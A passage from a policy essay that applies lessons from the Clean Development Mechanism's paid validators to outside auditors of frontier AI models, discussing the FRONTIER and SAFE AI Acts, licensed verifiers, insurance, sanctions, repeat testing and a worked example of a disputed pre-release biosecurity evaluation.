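Under the Kyoto Protocol, developing countries had no emission limits, so a host country lost nothing when a CDM project there earned worthless credits. Under the Paris Agreement, every country sets a target, and a country that sells a credit has to add that tonne back to its own reported emissions. Cames and colleagues point out that a host with an ambitious target therefore has a reason to block credits for cuts that never happened, because it would have to make up the difference at home. Such a host could be the party Lund found missing from the CDM, one that loses out when an audit is too lenient. But a country with a weak target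 can sell tonnes it does not need to meet that target, and Cames and colleagues expected much of the future supply of credits to come from such countries or from sources not covered by any target.

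## What the suspensions imply for AI evaluators paid by developers

AI developers invite outside evaluators to test their models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and usually decide who does the testing and on what terms. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The CDM's Board accredited validators and checked their work, but no federal law yet requires anyone to do the same for AI auditors. Two bills in Congress would add licensed private verifiers, and a draft of a third would put government testers inside the companies.

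### Payment and access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments at the companies with the most capable ("frontier") models rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a company gives an evaluator confidential information, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that the company can strongly influence what the evaluator tests, when it tests and what it publishes.

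Some evaluators do not charge developers. METR, a non-profit that tests new models, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. The UK AI Security Institute is a publicly funded government body.

An evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the developer for access. If it publishes a harsh report, the developer can exclude the evaluator from the next round of testing. In the model of the validator's choice, *V* would then stand for the value of early access to future AI models, which may matter to a research group as much as money. Turning down fees is therefore only a partial remedy, and a legal right of access would help unpaid evaluators more.

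### The commitments due by 31 December

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they agreed in early December. By the end of the year, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

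The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines that do exist allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply, and the company will write those standards itself. CDM validators also worked for years before they had an auditing manual, but the project developers did not write it.

Four weeks' notice will probably favour auditors that the companies already know, because it leaves little time to find out whether an unfamiliar firm employs anyone who understands biological weapons.

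Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They asked Congress to require independent audits and to have the government set the safety standards.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make outside audits compulsory. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026. The July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require every large developer to hire a third party once a year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The very largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed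 by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the framework and the company's safety practices are good enough, and report at least every six months.

A developer could pay its yearly auditor but could not make the payment depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. This rule would not remove the auditor's hope of future contracts, which tempted CDM validators more than the fee for the current audit. The section on yearly audits does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

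The CDM's ban on conflicts of interest apparently did not cover payment by the project developer. An IVO would face stricter rules. It would have to report its funding sources and show that it was independent of the AI industry. But its income would come largely from AI developers, so the Commerce Department would have to decide what counted as independence.

In some ways the July text is better than the CDM's rules. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, whatever its verdict, while the CDM Board ruled only on projects that a validator had approved. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model, initially for up to 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The head of the Government Accountability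 Office, Congress's audit agency, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were.

However, the standard that IVOs would apply is vague. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the precautions met this standard, because nobody can measure the benefits or the risk precisely. CDM validators had similar freedom when they judged additionality.

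Trahan has since revised the bill, and some of the July provisions may have changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised version still relies on IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

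### Connecticut's pilot and the SAFE AI Act draft

Connecticut has already passed a law under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI. Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability.

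Certification would therefore be worth money to AI developers, as registration was to project developers in the CDM. Companies with weak safeguards presumably have the most to fear from lawsuits, so they would gain the most from a lenient verifier, as developers of non-additional projects did.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would rely on government evaluators instead. These evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time given how quickly the models are improving.

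### Private verifiers or government testers

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules would soon be outdated. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and competition would keep their standards high. The law professor Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation for such a system, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a step towards a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers.

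The CDM record supports the argument about expertise but is less encouraging about competition, because competition made it easier for disappointed developers to switch validators.

Supporters can reply that the government would revoke a lenient verifier's licence. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require revocation if models an IVO had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. Revocation is a harsher penalty than any the CDM Board imposed on a large validator, but like the Board's severity indicator, it would depend on somebody noticing the failure.

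The argument that private assessors would be faster is doubtful too. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), private assessors would have to build their industry from scratch, and with only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The CDM's Board could hardly have audited thousands of projects itself, but a government could plausibly hire enough people to test the models of five companies.

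### Insurers as evaluators

AI Frontiers objects to letting developers select and pay their verifiers and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would risk its own capital on its judgment of how safe a developer is.

The figures in this example are invented. A developer buys $2 billion of cover, and each year there is a 1% chance of a claim for the full amount, so the insurer's expected loss is $20 million a year. If the developer persuades the insurer that the chance is only 0.2%, the insurer will charge for an expected loss of $4 million and lose an average of $16 million a year. A verifier that accepted the same 0.2% estimate would collect its fee and lose nothing unless someone discovered the error.

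The insurer therefore has a better reason to be sceptical, but losses from rare disasters can take years to occur. With a 1% chance of a claim each year, the insurer has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Meanwhile, the most optimistic insurer can offer the lowest price and win the most customers. It also has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond the $2 billion it has agreed to cover. Some insurers seem reluctant to take on the risk at all, since Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

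Insurance also works only if courts can hold somebody liable. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. A careless IVO could therefore lose its licence but would usually keep its capital. The CDM's rule on replacing excess credits was stricter, though the Board never enforced it.

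### Safeguards for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but make them less dependent on their clients. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

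They also want someone to supervise the auditors. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at different levels and for different specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The programme and the non-profit would do roughly the same jobs as the CDM's Accreditation Panel and Board.

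Disclosure would probably achieve the least. Everybody in the CDM knew that project developers could choose and pay their validators, but knowing this did not help anyone identify which approvals were wrong. Standard terms would do more if they limited the developer's choice of auditor, since evidence from Italy and factory inspections suggests that who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. A cooling-off period would have been useful in the CDM, where carbon funds and banks hired auditors away from validators.

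Brundage and colleagues also distinguish four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires access to more confidential information and less reliance on what the company says. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third level or at the fourth, where an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. For now, an AI auditor has to trust much of what its client provides, as a CDM validator did.

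The paper has several dozen authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from a larger market for audits. But they would also have to follow the proposed rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods, so the proposal is not simply self-serving.

### A market with five clients

The CDM had hundreds of developers, so a large validator could lose one as a client and stay in business. If five IVOs shared five frontier developers equally, each IVO would have only one client.

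In the model of the validator's choice, an auditor with doubts gains by approving when *p* × *V* > *q* × *S*. For an IVO with one client, losing the client and losing the licence would cost about the same, because either would end the business. *V* and *S* cancel out, and the IVO gains by approving whenever

*p* > *q*

A bad approval is more profitable than an objection if the developer is more likely to drop the IVO for objecting than the government is to catch the bad approval. If the chance of losing the client is 20%, the government would have to catch more than one bad approval in five for honesty to be more profitable. In the earlier hydro example, an 8% chance of being caught was enough.

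This calculation is about a market that does not exist yet, and it leaves out some factors that would ease the pressure on verifiers. A developer with only four other IVOs to choose from might hesitate to drop its current one. A large firm with other business could survive the loss of an AI client, though it would also have less to fear from losing its licence. Still, payment by developers could plausibly put more pressure on AI verifiers than it did on CDM validators, which would make random assignment more valuable.

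### Competence and records

Any lesson for AI evaluators from the CDM assessors' findings is an inference. The finding that applies most readily to AI is that DNV assigned experts by broad sector. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk similarly puts help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons in a single category. A microbiologist who can judge whether a model's answer about growing a virus is dangerous may be unable to judge its answer about nerve agents. A licensing body should therefore approve evaluators separately for each narrow area, and the specialist certification that Brundage and colleagues propose could do this.

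The July text would require each applicant for an IVO licence to submit the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. It would also let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. A small IVO could therefore bring in a chemist when it needed one.

The licensing body would still have to decide what counts as a qualification. AI evaluators may be tempted to count earlier audits as expertise, as SGS did, because few people have long experience in such a young field. But someone who has run ten biology tests on AI models may never have worked in a laboratory. SGS responded by requiring experience outside auditing, which would be a sensible rule for AI testing too.

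Records should be easier to keep in AI testing than in the CDM, because a computer can save every question and answer. Judgements are more likely to go unrecorded, such as a decision that a worrying answer is too vague to be dangerous, or that a test was badly designed and should not count. The file should name the person who made each judgement and include their reasons and any disagreement from colleagues. Without this, a regulator could not detect a case like TÜV SÜD's.

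Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly provides for this. The yearly auditor would have to list everyone involved in the audit, and an IVO would have to keep its supporting materials for at least five years.

However, the July text would also let a developer restrict the yearly auditor's note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. This makes sense because a stolen audit file could help somebody steal or misuse a model. But an auditor who could not take notes might, like DNV, be unable to show who had checked what. A reasonable compromise would be to store the full file at the developer's offices and let the regulator read it there, with some way to prove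 that nobody had altered it.

### Repeat tests and publication

AI evaluations are well suited to back-checks like those of the pollution readings in Gujarat, because a second team can put the same questions to the same version of a model. If an evaluator reported that a model gave dangerous answers to 2 of 200 requests and the second team got 14 of 200, the regulator would have good reason to ask the evaluator what happened. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

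The comparison with pollution readings is imperfect because the level of soot in a chimney does not depend on the auditor's skill, while a skilled tester can often get a model to do things that a less skilled one cannot. Tests can therefore show that a model can do something dangerous, but they cannot prove that it can't. If the second team finds more danger than the first, the first team missed something, perhaps because it lacked skill rather than because it was biased. If both teams find little, they may both have missed a danger.

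The July text would let the Commerce Department order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an evaluator's findings. The department should choose some of these at random, as in Gujarat, because an evaluator that expects a repeat test only after a scandal has less reason to be careful. But a second team could not settle whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, just as a second validator could not have settled whether a project was additional.

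The July text would allow less secrecy than the CDM did. A developer would have 30 days to publish a summary of each IVO report and a copy with sensitive passages removed. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review if they thought the developer had removed too much.

The public would also need to see inspection reports on the evaluators. Most of these should be safe to publish, because a finding that an evaluator has no qualified chemist, for example, does not help anyone make a weapon.

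An evaluator's findings also go out of date faster than a validator's. An AI company can change its model or safeguards in a day, so Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A published report should at least identify the exact version the evaluator tested.

### Sanctions and large evaluators

A regulator of AI evaluators would need penalties short of full suspension even more than the CDM did. If its only serious penalty were revoking a licence, it might hesitate to punish a firm that worked for half the industry. The July text allows corrective action as well as loss of licence, but the Commerce Department would have to work out the details. The table gives one possible scale of penalties.

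| Fault | Possible sanction | Closest CDM precedent |
|---|---|---|
| No record of who reviewed a result | Deadline for correction, with the finding made public | The corrections required of DNV and SGS |
| No qualified expert in one risk area | Suspension in that area only | KEMCO, which kept three of its fifteen sectors |
| Repeat tests keep finding errors | More repeat tests at the evaluator's expense | Spot checks, which validators had to pay for |
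| Approval despite serious doubts on file | Full suspension, and a review of past work by another evaluator | TÜV SÜD's suspension, but without the review |

DNV's suspension held up its clients' credits, but suspending an IVO under the July text of the FRONTIER Act would not hold up its clients' models, because developers would not need an IVO's approval to release them. The clients could continue to sell their models with no outside verifier watching them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a suspension might hold up new models, which would give developers a strong reason to press for a quick reinstatement.

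A regulator therefore needs a plan for who will take over an evaluator's clients before it suspends that evaluator. Suppose one evaluator works for three of the five frontier developers and a second works for the other two. If the regulator suspends the first, the second has to go from two clients to five at once. It would need two and a half times as many staff, and would probably have to hire the extra people from the suspended firm.

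A government testing team could take over a suspended evaluator's work, which is a good reason to have such a team even if private firms do most evaluations. Each developer could also use two evaluators at all times, so that if one lost its licence, the other would already know the developer's models.

### A doubt four days before release

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model refuses at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. Four days before the release, an evaluator tries 200 such requests, and seven of the answers look dangerous. If the claim were true, a test of 200 requests would produce seven or more such answers less than 1% of the time.

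The developer replies that five of the seven answers contain only textbook material. That would leave two failures in 200, exactly the 1% that the developer's claim allows. The evaluator's biologist agrees about two of the five answers but thinks the other three go beyond the textbooks, which makes five failures. If the claim were true, a sample of 200 would still contain five or more failures about 5% of the time, so the evaluator has reason to seriously doubt the claim but hasn't disproved it.

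Another 800 requests would probably settle the matter, because a failure rate of 2.5% would produce about 20 dangerous answers and a rate of 1% only about eight. But the biologist would need more than a week to read all the answers.

If the developer hired the evaluator, the easiest choice is to accept the developer's reading of the three disputed answers. The report then gives two failures in 200, which pleases the client without anyone having lied. If the evaluator asks for a delay instead, the developer can refuse and hire someone else next time. The July text would not help much here. An IVO would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, but a disagreement over three answers is not such a conclusion. The model would probably be released on time, and the government might not hear about the doubt until the IVO's next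 report, up to six months later.

Under pooled assignment, a public body would have drawn the evaluator at random and paid it from a common fund. The evaluator could report five failures without losing future work, and the public body could ask a second team's biologist to judge the same seven answers, perhaps within the four days. But if only one firm in the pool employed a biologist, that firm would get every job that needed one, and it might come to know the developer as well as any hired evaluator would. The developer could still release the model on time unless the law allowed somebody to stop it.

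Government testers under the draft SAFE AI Act would have no client to lose, and the Commerce Secretary could hold back the model until they had finished the other 800 requests. They might still face other pressures if the government wants the model released for economic or military reasons, or if they hope to work for the developer one day.

Government testing would achieve much less without the power to delay a release. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework in which a federal agency must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. If testers had four days left and more than a week of work to do, the developer could release the model before they finished. Changing who hires the evaluator would make doubts easier to report, but somebody would still need the power to postpone the release while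 the evaluator resolved them.

### Differences from the CDM

AI evaluation in the United States has little equivalent to the CDM's Accreditation Panel or Board. Connecticut may approve up to five IVOs, but the federal licensing system exists only in bills, and the accreditation programme of Brundage and colleagues is still a proposal. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The government therefore already has some say over releases, but developers cannot count on the next administration to treat them the same way. Most of the CDM's lessons about sanctions and inspections will be useful only once somebody has the authority to apply them.

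It is also uncertain how much payment affects AI evaluators' findings. The best evidence on auditors comes from audits of pollution readings and municipal budgets, and AI testers may respond differently. An experiment on whole assessments would be slow, because five developers with two reports a year each would take 60 years to match the 600 audits suggested for a CDM test.

Testing individual judgements would be quicker. Researchers could give several hundred biologists the same set of model answers, telling half that they were working for the developer and half that they were working for a regulator. If the first group rated fewer answers as dangerous, the difference would directly measure bias. It would be a mild form of that bias, since nobody's next contract would depend on the ratings.

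AI developers also have more reason than CDM developers to want an honest audit. The owner of a dam lost nothing if its credits represented no real emission cuts, but an AI company whose model helped cause a disaster could face lawsuits and lose customers. Once a model is public, thousands of users and researchers can also find its faults and complain, which hardly anyone did in the CDM. A model that a company uses only internally does not get this scrutiny, and the evaluator may be the only outsider who sees it.
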